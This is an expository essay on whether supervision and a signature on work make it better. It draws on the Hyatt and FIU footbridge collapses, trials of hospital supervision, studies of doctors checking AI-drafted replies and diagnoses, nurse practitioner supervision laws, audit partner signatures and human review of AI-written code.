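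Since 2008, Missouri has had a written procedure for delegating part of a design (*Mo. Code Regs. tit. 20 § 2030-21.020*). A specialty engineer works to the engineer of record's written requirements and seals the delegated part. The engineer of record must then confirm in writing that the part meets those requirements and suits the project. This rule might have prevented the misunderstanding between Duncan and Havens, because Duncan would have had to put his requirements in writing. It would give less protection if those requirements were wrong, since the specialty engineer could meet them and still produce a weak connection.

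### The footbridge that failed at a joint

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge that Florida International University had commissioned beside its Miami campus collapsed during construction. Its 174-foot main span fell 18.5 feet onto an eight-lane road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

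The bridge was a truss, a frame of connected members, usually arranged in triangles. Most truss bridges are steel and have two parallel trusses, but this one was concrete and had a single truss down the middle, between the deck and a canopy. The NTSB found no other bridge like it. At the north end, diagonal member 11 and vertical member 12 met the deck at the same point. Member 11 pushed down on the deck and also towards the end of the bridge. The joint between the members and the deck had to resist that horizontal push to keep the members from sliding along the deck.

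Two errors by the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made this joint appear much safer than it was. The NTSB found that the load on the joint was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated. FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength because it used the wrong loads and load factors in that calculation.

FIGG also wrongly believed that the bridge had redundancy, meaning that other parts could carry the load if one failed. When the joint failed, the whole span came down. The national bridge specification recommends a factor of at least 1.05 for parts without redundancy, but an allowance of that size would not have made up for a load nearly double the designers' figure.

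The errors were in FIGG's own calculations, and the NTSB did not treat this as plan stamping, in which an engineer seals a stranger's drawings. An engineer can take part in a design from start to finish and still get an important number wrong. Responsible charge makes clear who is accountable for an error, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

### What the peer reviewer left out

FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, for an independent peer review to verify that the bridge could carry its loads. But Louis Berger did not evaluate the joints where the truss met the deck and canopy, including the one that failed.

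The review also did not consider the stages of construction. Builders had cast the main span beside the road and moved it onto two piers. It collapsed before they had added the planned second span, pylon and row of steel pipes, so a reviewer who looked only at the finished bridge would not have analysed the structure that was standing over the traffic.

The reviewer acknowledged that he should have examined the joints and the construction stages, but said there had not been enough money or time. The NTSB also found that the firm was not qualified for the job. The Florida Department of Transportation had not prequalified it for this kind of review, and NTSB staff faulted both FIGG and the department for that, according to Equipment World's *NTSB*. No guideline specifically required a reviewer to check the joints or the construction stages. The NTSB listed the inadequate review as a contributing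 cause and recommended that future reviews cover both.

A second engineer's approval covers only what that engineer examined, but the people relying on it may not know what that was. Louis Berger's review counted as a review of the bridge, even though it left out the joints that held the bridge together. By contrast, the inspection agency on the Hyatt project reported in August 1979 that it could not reach the hanging walkways when it inspected bolted connections. Readers of that report could have asked for another inspection, but people relying on an approval that doesn't mention its omissions have no reason to ask for one.

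FIGG also chose and paid the firm that checked its work. The evidence does not show that this influenced the reviewer, who blamed his budget and schedule. But a designer who sets a reviewer's fee can unintentionally limit the review, because the fee determines how many calculations the reviewer has time to repeat.

### Nineteen days of cracks

The joint began to crack as soon as the span supported its own weight. The cracks grew over the next 19 days, through the span's move onto its piers on 10 March. By 13 March, some were three to four inches deep. Days before the collapse, they were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019).

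The construction and inspection firms saw the cracks, reported them to FIGG and asked for guidance. FIGG's engineer of record repeatedly told them that the cracks were not a safety concern. On the day of the collapse, the firms met to discuss his repair plan, which involved retightening the steel rods inside member 11. Nobody had obtained an independent review of the plan, and the span fell while a crew was carrying it out.

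When the bridge collapsed, two westbound lanes beneath it were closed, but the other six lanes were open and cars had stopped under the bridge at a red light. Closing the whole road would probably have saved the five people who died in vehicles. The NTSB said that the builder, the design firm, the inspection firm, the university and the state transportation department had all failed to stop work and act to close the road. The university said it had relied on the professionals to tell it about safety concerns.

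Reporting the cracks was not enough because everyone waited for one engineer's answer, and he was judging his own design. He may have sincerely believed that his calculations were right, in which case he would have seen the cracks as a surface defect and not as evidence of an error. The other firms knew less about the design but had no calculations of their own to defend. They needed a rule requiring them to stop work and close the road when a crack exceeded a certain size, until an outside engineer had examined it. The NTSB recommended that Florida's oversight procedures put more emphasis on closing bridges and roads when cracks exceed what sound engineering judgment would accept.

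People had also raised concerns about the Hyatt atrium before the hotel opened. In October 1979, the architect's daily log mentioned a report that fitters were refusing to work on one of the walkways because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium connections. The architect asked Gillum to review the design, but the commission found that he did not do so and misled the owner and the architect about it. A full review could have revealed the overloaded connections while the walkways were empty.

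### What failures leave out

Because investigators study projects that failed, two collapses cannot show what share of stamped drawings go unread, or how many errors peer review catches.

Investigators also know which joint to examine, whereas Louis Berger's reviewer would have had to check every joint in an unusual bridge without knowing that one was under-designed. Still, anyone who recalculated the load independently should have seen that it was nearly twice the designers' estimate. But the NTSB could not rerun the review with a larger budget, so its conclusion about the review is less certain than its conclusion about the joint. The Bureau, by contrast, could test its main claim about the Hyatt, that the one-rod connection would have held that evening, by loading a beam in a laboratory.

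Neither agency set out to decide who had broken a professional rule. The mayor asked the Bureau for the most probable cause of the collapse, and the engineers' conduct emerged mainly in the licensing case. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages suits over the accidents they cover.

A search that starts with failures can miss defective work that is still standing, such as the Hyatt's third-floor walkway before the 1981 collapse. It hung from its own rods, so the fabricator's change did not add another walkway's weight to its connections, and it stayed up that night. But its connections had only about 53 percent of the strength expected under the code, less than in the original design for the two walkways that fell. It had been in use for about a year, and the owner took it down five days after the collapse.

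## What controlled experiments show about supervising and checking

Accident investigators can only infer what closer supervision or checking would have changed. Medical researchers have tested both, with doctors in training and, more recently, with doctors who check the work of AI systems. Their results apply only by analogy to engineers who seal work they did not produce.

### Attending physicians on morning rounds

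Residents on a teaching ward visit each patient every morning and decide the day's care, with or without an attending physician. Kathleen Finn, a physician who studies these work rounds, told Physician's Weekly that attending physicians were increasingly joining them on the assumption that closer supervision is better for both patients and teaching.

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested that assumption for nine months at a large academic hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians each worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, they joined work rounds for patients already in the hospital, and in the other, they stayed away from those rounds but were available. Because every attending worked under both arrangements, a few unusually careful doctors could not skew the comparison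 much.

The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day). There were 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95 percent confidence interval, 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 when the attendings joined rounds (76.9 to 104.0). The rate was about 15 percent lower with closer supervision, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if closer supervision made no difference.

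Finn and colleagues concluded that the extra supervision did not significantly reduce errors, but this does not show that it had no effect. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating the arms as independent, gives a range from 44 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to 11 more. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

The effects on the trainees were clearer. Rounds took the same time either way, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes with an attending present and 64 minutes without one. With an attending present, 72 percent of interns felt autonomous, compared with 91 percent without one. Among more senior residents, the figures were 58 and 97 percent. Interns also felt less efficient with an attending present. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had taken part.

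These drawbacks matter because residents are supposed to be learning to work alone. They may be larger at this hospital than elsewhere. Ciarkowski, a clinical instructor of medicine who summarised the trial for hospital doctors, noted that it took place at a single centre whose programme emphasises residents' autonomy.

### A specialist in the unit at night

In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested a more expensive kind of supervision, in which an intensivist (a physician who specialises in intensive care) stays in the unit all night. Many hospitals had begun to do this. For a year, the researchers randomly assigned each week in the 24-bed medical intensive care unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to one of two arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist was in the unit from seven in the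 evening to seven in the morning and took charge of all the patients. In the others, the residents covered the night and could telephone the daytime specialists at home.

The night specialist made no detectable difference to the main outcome, how long patients stayed in the unit. The rate of discharge in weeks with a night specialist was 0.98 times the rate in other weeks (interval 0.88 to 1.09). Of the 820 patients who arrived in weeks with a night specialist, 19 percent died in the unit, compared with 18 percent of the 778 others. Kerlin and colleagues also found no benefit among the patients they had expected to benefit most, who were those admitted at night, the sickest, and those who arrived when the residents were least experienced.

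This null result is stronger evidence of no effect than the one from the morning rounds, at least for length of stay, because the researchers had an 86 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent change in the discharge rate. The result for deaths is less certain because the interval runs from about two fewer deaths per hundred patients to five more, and preventing two would be a good reason to pay for a night specialist.

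Most residents who answered a survey liked having the specialist there. They thought it improved care and still left them enough autonomy, unlike the residents whose attendings joined morning rounds. But fewer than half of the eligible residents replied, and the researchers acknowledged framing the questions positively. A resident alone at night with a very sick patient may also welcome help that would feel like interference on a routine round.

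### More supervision compared with some

Neither trial had an unsupervised group. Even in weeks without a night specialist, residents in the Philadelphia unit had to discuss every new admission and critical event with an intensivist or a fellow within an hour, in person or by telephone. The resident in the earlier pneumonia example, who tells nobody until eight, has less supervision. In the ACGME's terms, Kerlin and colleagues compared something like direct supervision with a strict form of indirect supervision, and did not test a cosignature the next day.

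They offered several explanations for their result. The unit had strong specialist staffing by day, so there may have been little left to improve. An extra doctor at night can also interrupt continuity of care, which could offset the benefits. Well-trained residents who can phone a specialist may do as well as a specialist at the bedside. Or the specialist may save some patients, but too few for a trial of 1,598 patients to detect.

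An earlier observational study that Kerlin and colleagues describe gives the first explanation some support. In 22 American units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day, death rates were lower if the unit had an intensivist at night. In 27 units where intensivists already took part in every patient's care by day, death rates were not lower with a night intensivist. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, a review, also cites a study in which deaths among premature babies fell after a unit brought in a resident neonatologist or neonatal fellow. These studies are weaker evidence than a trial, because hospitals that pay for night cover may be better in other ways. But they suggest that introducing expert supervision helps more than adding a second layer of it.

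### Drafts that doctors sent to patients

Many primary care doctors have started using AI tools to draft replies to patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics. The doctor reads the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it under their own name, which is a small, everyday case of signing work they did not produce.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the doctors had edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

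According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error in the drafts. The errors were either inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts without edits, yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the 20 doctors changed nothing, and 13 to 15 left the error in. At least four doctors per draft must therefore have edited the text without properly fixing the error. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of review would count these doctors as having checked the draft carefully.

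Doctors who write their replies from scratch also make mistakes and leave things out. The simulation had no comparison group of such doctors, so it cannot show whether the drafts made the replies worse.

Doctors may be choosier in ordinary practice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting began with a blank reply instead of the draft for 42 percent of 919 messages. When they used the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text only 43 percent of the time. The researchers had not planted errors in the drafts, so the study does not measure how many mistakes clinicians noticed.

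Checking can work much better than it did in the simulation. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A misheard word often makes a sentence absurd, which a reader can notice without knowing the patient. The review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. If a fluent reply leaves out a drug warning, nothing in the text alerts the doctor to the omission.

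### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial to measure it in physicians who consult ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants did.

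Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the first group's diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 percent on average and the second group's at 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). That figure averages over all six cases, but the second group received wrong advice on only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with wrong advice.

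Every doctor in this trial had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below the unaided level. In another randomized study, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that showing them visual explanations did not solve the problem.

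Licensing rules rely on the signer's competence, so it matters whether expertise helps people resist wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

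When the software's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to make readers trust the software in the way NSPE's panel had warned against in case 90-6, although the study had no comparison group that did not see those ten.

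Citations can also mislead the person checking an answer, though they should make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) built CORA, which answers dermatology questions and links its answers to textbooks, guidelines and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on their own. After each question, they read CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

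CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But how they responded to a disagreement depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
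| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and the interval around 35 percent runs from 17 to 53. The researchers also did not assign good or bad citations at random, so a physician who already doubted his own answer may have been more willing to see support in the citation. Even so, the physicians looked at the evidence behind the answer, as a careful reviewer should, and those who thought the evidence was good were the most likely to give up a right answer.

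One remedy is to tell doctors when to doubt the AI's advice. A 2026 follow-up by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three AI models from different families. The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

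The cues probably worked by directing the doctors' limited attention to the doubtful cases. But they help only if the three models don't share ChatGPT's mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could persuade doctors as much as a citation that seems to support it.

### What was missing from the tests

Errors were common in these experiments. The advice was wrong in half of the written cases, four of the 18 patient messages and 12 of the 40 mammograms after the first ten. A supervisor who signs for a good resident or a reliable program may review hundreds of items without finding a serious error, and it is hard to keep looking closely for errors that almost never appear. The experiments may therefore make checking look better than it is in routine work.

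The experiments may also make checking look worse than it is in practice. None of the doctors could lose a licence or injure a patient by approving a bad answer, and some would surely have read more carefully if those risks had been real. They also could not do most of what a doctor with doubts does in practice, such as examining the patient again or asking the resident why she chose that drug. The experiments do not show which bias is larger. To find out whether the threat of discipline makes people check better, researchers would have to vary the penalty, and none of these studies did.

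The tasks were also short. Six cases in 75 minutes leaves about twelve minutes for each, whereas an engineer of record may follow a design for months and learn which staff tend to make mistakes. Because the experiments test people who are seeing a finished answer for the first time, they are a fair model of a physician with a queue of notes to cosign or an engineer reviewing a stranger's drawings, but a poor model of a supervisor who was involved throughout.

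### Taking part early or reviewing at the end

The engineering rules are based on the assumption that a signer who took part in the work will do better than one who only reviewed the result. None of these experiments tests that assumption directly. Among the experiments on human supervision, the morning rounds trial comes closest, because it compared discussions that attendings joined with discussions that residents held without them. But it did not establish whether the attendings' presence reduced errors.

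In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other gave their own before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system then compared the two opinions and commented on where they disagreed.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, those who saw it second scored 82 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 75 percent. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the parts of the test that would affect treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval of 1.1 to 16.

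That result gives little support to the idea that signers should form their own view first, but the AI in that test was usually right. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored at least as well as either group of doctors. The radiologists' results suggest that starting from the AI's answer would be a bad strategy when that answer is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that doctors influenced the AI, even though it was supposed to give an independent opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An AI that has seen the signer's opinion may repeat it, and the signer could mistake this for independent agreement.

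This points to a drawback of early involvement that the engineering rules do not address. An engineer who directs a design understands it better than an outsider but is less independent of it, as FIGG's engineer of record was when he judged the cracks in the Miami footbridge. NSPE's position does not solve this, because under it the same person directs and reviews the work.

Researchers could directly test whether senior engineers catch more problems by taking part in design decisions or by reviewing the finished calculations. They could give several teams of junior engineers, or several AI agents, the same design task with a hidden trap in the specification, randomly assign senior engineers to one of the two roles, and count how many traps each group caught. Both groups of senior engineers would need the same number of hours, because an engineer who joins at the start usually spends longer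 on the job, and the extra time alone could explain a better result.

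## What law changes, surveys and workplace data show

Most of the experiments on supervision took place in a single hospital or used a handful of written cases. A state law affects the supervision of thousands of clinicians, and states change their laws at different times. When some states stop requiring nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a physician and others keep the requirement, researchers can compare the two groups to estimate the requirement's effect.

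### Comparing states that changed with states that did not

Suppose two states each record 12 malpractice payments per 1,000 physicians. One drops its supervision requirement, and five years later its rate is 8. The other keeps the requirement, and its rate falls to 10 over the same period. The rate fell by 4 in the first state and by 2 in the state where the law stayed the same, so the estimated effect of the change is a fall of 2 payments per 1,000 physicians. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

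The method assumes that payments in the first state would have followed the same trend as those in the second if the law had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that, and states do not change their laws at random. A legislature may drop the requirement because doctors are scarce, or because nurse practitioners there already have a good record. Markowitz and Smith (2023) report in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* that the states that have always allowed independent practice tend to be smaller and more rural.

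Researchers can test the assumption in part. Markowitz and Smith left out the states that had always allowed independence and checked whether the remaining states had moved in parallel before any of them changed the law. They also looked for other medical laws passed in the same year and found almost none. They then repeated the analysis for registered nurses, whom these laws do not cover, because a shift in those nurses' records would probably have had another cause. They report that their results held up, but such checks cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

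### Malpractice payments by physicians

*The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael, Safriet and Buerhaus, 2018) used a federal database of malpractice payments from 1999 to 2012. Among states that had not limited malpractice lawsuits, those that required full supervision of nurse practitioners had about 13 payments per 1,000 physicians. Those that let nurse practitioners work independently had about 9, or 31 percent fewer.

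The result depends heavily on a state's other malpractice laws. Many states cap damages for pain and suffering, and some make each defendant pay only for their own share of the fault. Some reduce damages by the amount the patient's insurance has paid. The table compares each combination with a baseline of full supervision and none of these reforms.

| Supervision of nurse practitioners | No reforms | Damages cap only | Own share of fault only | All three reforms |
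|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always required | Baseline | −11% | −13% | −17% |
| Required only for prescribing | −26% | −10% | −15% | +16% |
| Not required | −31% | −6% | −23% | +17% |

In states with a damages cap, physicians made no fewer payments where nurse practitioners were independent than where they were supervised. The two increases in the last column could easily be due to chance. Only eight states moved to independence during the study, five of them in 2010 or later, so the whole analysis rests on few law changes.

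McMichael and colleagues suggest that physicians pay for some of their nurse practitioners' mistakes because supervision laws make it easier for patients to hold physicians liable, as in Collip's case in Indiana. They describe their finding as a correlation and draw no conclusion about the quality of care.

Markowitz and Smith extended the analysis to 2019, by which time twenty states had made the change. Payments by physicians fell by 21 to 24 percent after a state dropped the requirement. Payments by nurse practitioners did not rise, and neither did reports of licensing action against them for unsafe practice or improper prescribing.

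The 21 to 24 percent fall in physicians' payments is surprisingly large. In an average state, physicians made about 181 payments a year and nurse practitioners about three, so the fall is roughly 40 payments. If those claims had simply moved to nurse practitioners, their total would have risen more than tenfold. Some patients may not sue when there is no physician to name, and physicians who no longer supervise may have more time for their own patients. But Markowitz and Smith cite a study of internal medicine doctors in which 13.5 percent of paid claims involved failure to monitor subordinates, such as nurses. Even if all those claims had disappeared, payments would have fallen by less than they did. Some of the fall may therefore come from differences between the states that the model did not capture.

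The lack of a rise among nurse practitioners also does not rule out a modest increase in harm, because they made so few payments. In 30 percent of the state-years, they made none. Payments take a median of four years to reach the database, and most injured patients never receive one.

*Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates* found no significant difference in physician assistants' malpractice payments between states with strict laws and states with permissive laws from 2010 to 2019. One of the six reforms studied was associated with a small increase in risk for physician assistants.

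### Access, prescribing and everyday care

The strongest argument for dropping the requirement is that patients can get care more easily, but research on this is mixed. Markowitz and Smith cite two studies in which states with independent practice gained more nurse practitioners, and a later one that found no change in supply. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen cite Traczynski and Udalova, who found more use of health care and some evidence of better quality, and Alexander and Schnell, who found better access and outcomes in mental health. Stange found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners had little effect on access or prices.

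Supervision can also make care more expensive. A study summarised in the Mercatus Center's *Scope-of-Practice Laws* found that limiting nurse practitioners' power to prescribe raised the cost of a routine child check-up by about $16, or 16 percent, and had no discernible effect on infant mortality.

Most studies of quality find that patients do as well or better after a state drops the requirement. But many of them measure the health of all patients in a state and cannot tell who was treated by a nurse practitioner. Markowitz and Smith single out three that can:

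- Kurtzman and colleagues looked at community health centres and found no difference in advice on quitting smoking, treatment for depression or prescriptions for high cholesterol.
- Smith found that independent nurse practitioners were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately or to order unnecessary scans.
- McMichael found that nurse practitioners prescribed more opioids after the change while physicians prescribed fewer, so that total opioid prescriptions fell.

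The three studies measured routine care. None measured whether a physician who reads a tenth of the charts catches the rare serious problem that a nurse practitioner misses, which might be where the review is most useful.

### Emergency departments for veterans

Chan and Chen found worse results for nurse practitioners in a different setting. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision. Chan and Chen then studied 1.1 million visits to its emergency departments.

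Chan and Chen estimated the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner by comparing patients who came to the same emergency department at similar times, but on days with different staffing. Patients who arrive when more nurse practitioners are on duty are more likely to see one, and the rota does not affect when patients fall ill. Simply comparing nurse practitioners' patients with other patients would have been misleading, because emergency departments tend to send healthier patients to nurse practitioners.

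On average, patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11 percent longer, and their emergency care cost 7 percent more. Their rate of preventable hospital admission over the next 30 days was higher by 20 percent of the average. The effect on deaths was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11. The simple comparison had shown lower costs and fewer preventable admissions for nurse practitioners' patients, which shows how much the choice of patients can distort such studies.

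The gap between nurse practitioners and physicians was smaller for patients with less complicated conditions and, for some outcomes, among more experienced clinicians. Differences within each profession were much larger than the average difference between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38 percent of the time. A law that accepts any licensed physician as a supervisor could therefore often put a physician in charge of a more productive nurse practitioner.

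Both professions have an interest in how people read the study. The American Medical Association, which opposes independent practice, promoted it in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. The president of the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the methods of the 2022 draft, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*.

Chan and Chen's results conflict less with the law-change studies than they first appear to, because the studies measure different effects. A law-change study measures what happens across a state when supervision ends, including any gain to patients who see a nurse practitioner sooner or would otherwise have seen nobody. Chan and Chen measured what happens when patients already at the hospital see a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. The settings and outcomes also differ. An emergency patient may have an undiagnosed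 and urgent problem, and an avoidable hospital stay seldom leads to a malpractice payment.

Neither kind of study isolates what a supervisor adds to a particular decision. The emergency department study compared physicians with nurse practitioners who worked without supervision. Measuring the value of supervision would also require a comparison with physician-supervised nurse practitioners in the same departments. Chan and Chen mention a study by Currie and Zhang of primary care for veterans, in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done no worse than physicians. Most of that study covers years when supervision was still required, so supervision could explain the better result, but so could the simpler cases in primary care.

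### What nurse practitioners pay for an agreement

*The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, by Martin and Alexander, reports a national survey of nurses with advanced training. Nurses who paid their collaborating physician often paid more than $6,000 a year, and some paid as much as $50,000. Those in rural areas and in nurse-run clinics were one and a half to six times more likely to be charged.

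A physician who reads charts should be paid for the time, so a fee alone does not show that he signs without reviewing them. Reviewing forty charts a month at five minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, that is $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. A fee of $50,000 a year would cover almost 28 hours a month at that rate. If a nurse practitioner pays that much and hears from her physician twice a year, most of the fee is for his signature rather than his time.

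Other surveys suggest that contact is often limited. *How collaborative practice agreements impede the provision of vital behavioral health services* combined interviews with 94 psychiatric nurses and survey answers from 699. The nurses described high out-of-pocket fees, irregular communication with their supervisors, and state-required chart reviews. In an Ohio survey, *Frustrated in Ohio*, nurses who were more frustrated with the state's collaboration law reported fewer collaborative contacts with their physicians. Frustrated nurses may avoid the physician, or they may be frustrated because the physician rarely calls.

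These surveys asked nurses, who have reasons to dislike the requirement. The nursing boards' association NCSBN, which sponsored the national survey, has publicised its conclusion that legislatures should abolish the agreements. The fees nurses reported are probably more reliable than their opinions about the agreements' value, because a nurse knows what she paid. But the surveys cannot show how many charts physicians actually read.

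The payment arrangement is a problem even when the physician is conscientious. In a clinic that a nurse practitioner owns, the nurse practitioner pays the supervising physician, who loses the fee if he ends the agreement. FIGG's peer reviewer in Miami was in a similar position. Clients also pay engineers, but an engineer in responsible charge is paid to produce a design, whereas a collaborating physician may be paid mainly so that someone else can work legally.

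### Audit partners who sign or are named

Accounting offers a cleaner test of whether naming the person responsible is enough to improve the work. A senior accountant called the audit partner leads a firm's audit of a company, but for many years the audit report in some countries carried only the firm's name. Regulators in several countries then required the partner to sign the report personally or be named publicly. The rules did not change how to do an audit, so any improvement would come mainly from making the partner identifiable.

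In 2005, working parties of ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, proposed in *Shareholder involvement* that audit partners be named to make audits more transparent to shareholders. Researchers found several signs of better audits in the first year after the partner's signature became compulsory. Companies reported fewer unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign that managers are shaping the profit figure, and were less likely to only just reach an earnings target. Auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports and charged higher fees. Comparisons with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the result.

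By contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues detected no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands adopted a similar rule. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and with audits in Britain, which did not adopt its rule at the same time.

The American rule requires less of the partner, who does not have to sign the audit report. Under Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, the firm instead names the partner on a separate form within 35 days of the report, according to CFO Dive. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017. According to Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used companies whose reports came out just before that date, and so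 did not need the form, as a comparison group. They found that the rule had no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures of audit quality.

Audit quality improved over the same period anyway (CPA Practice Advisor, 2019), so in a study of only the companies under the new rule, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the rule. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about the same first year, finding better audits and higher fees. The choice of comparison may be one reason for the difference. Cunningham and colleagues found that any effect appeared only on some measures, with some comparison groups or for some kinds of company.

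Several things could explain the difference between Britain and the United States. British partners personally sign the report, so they may feel more exposed than American partners, whose firms fill in a form weeks later. Opponents of the American rule argued that partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). If so, naming the partner would have less effect. The British rule took effect around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. The higher fees in Britain suggest that partners may have done more work or charged for more risk. Overall, the studies give only modest support to the idea that putting a name on work improves it.

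### Reviewing code that AI wrote

In software companies, one developer usually has to approve another's proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared program. These approvals leave detailed electronic records, so researchers can see what happens to checking when an AI system writes much of the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within twelve months, using AI tools. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes, according to the company's own labels.

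| Measure | Early figure | Late figure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Proposed changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues used the same method as the studies of state laws, comparing the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026.

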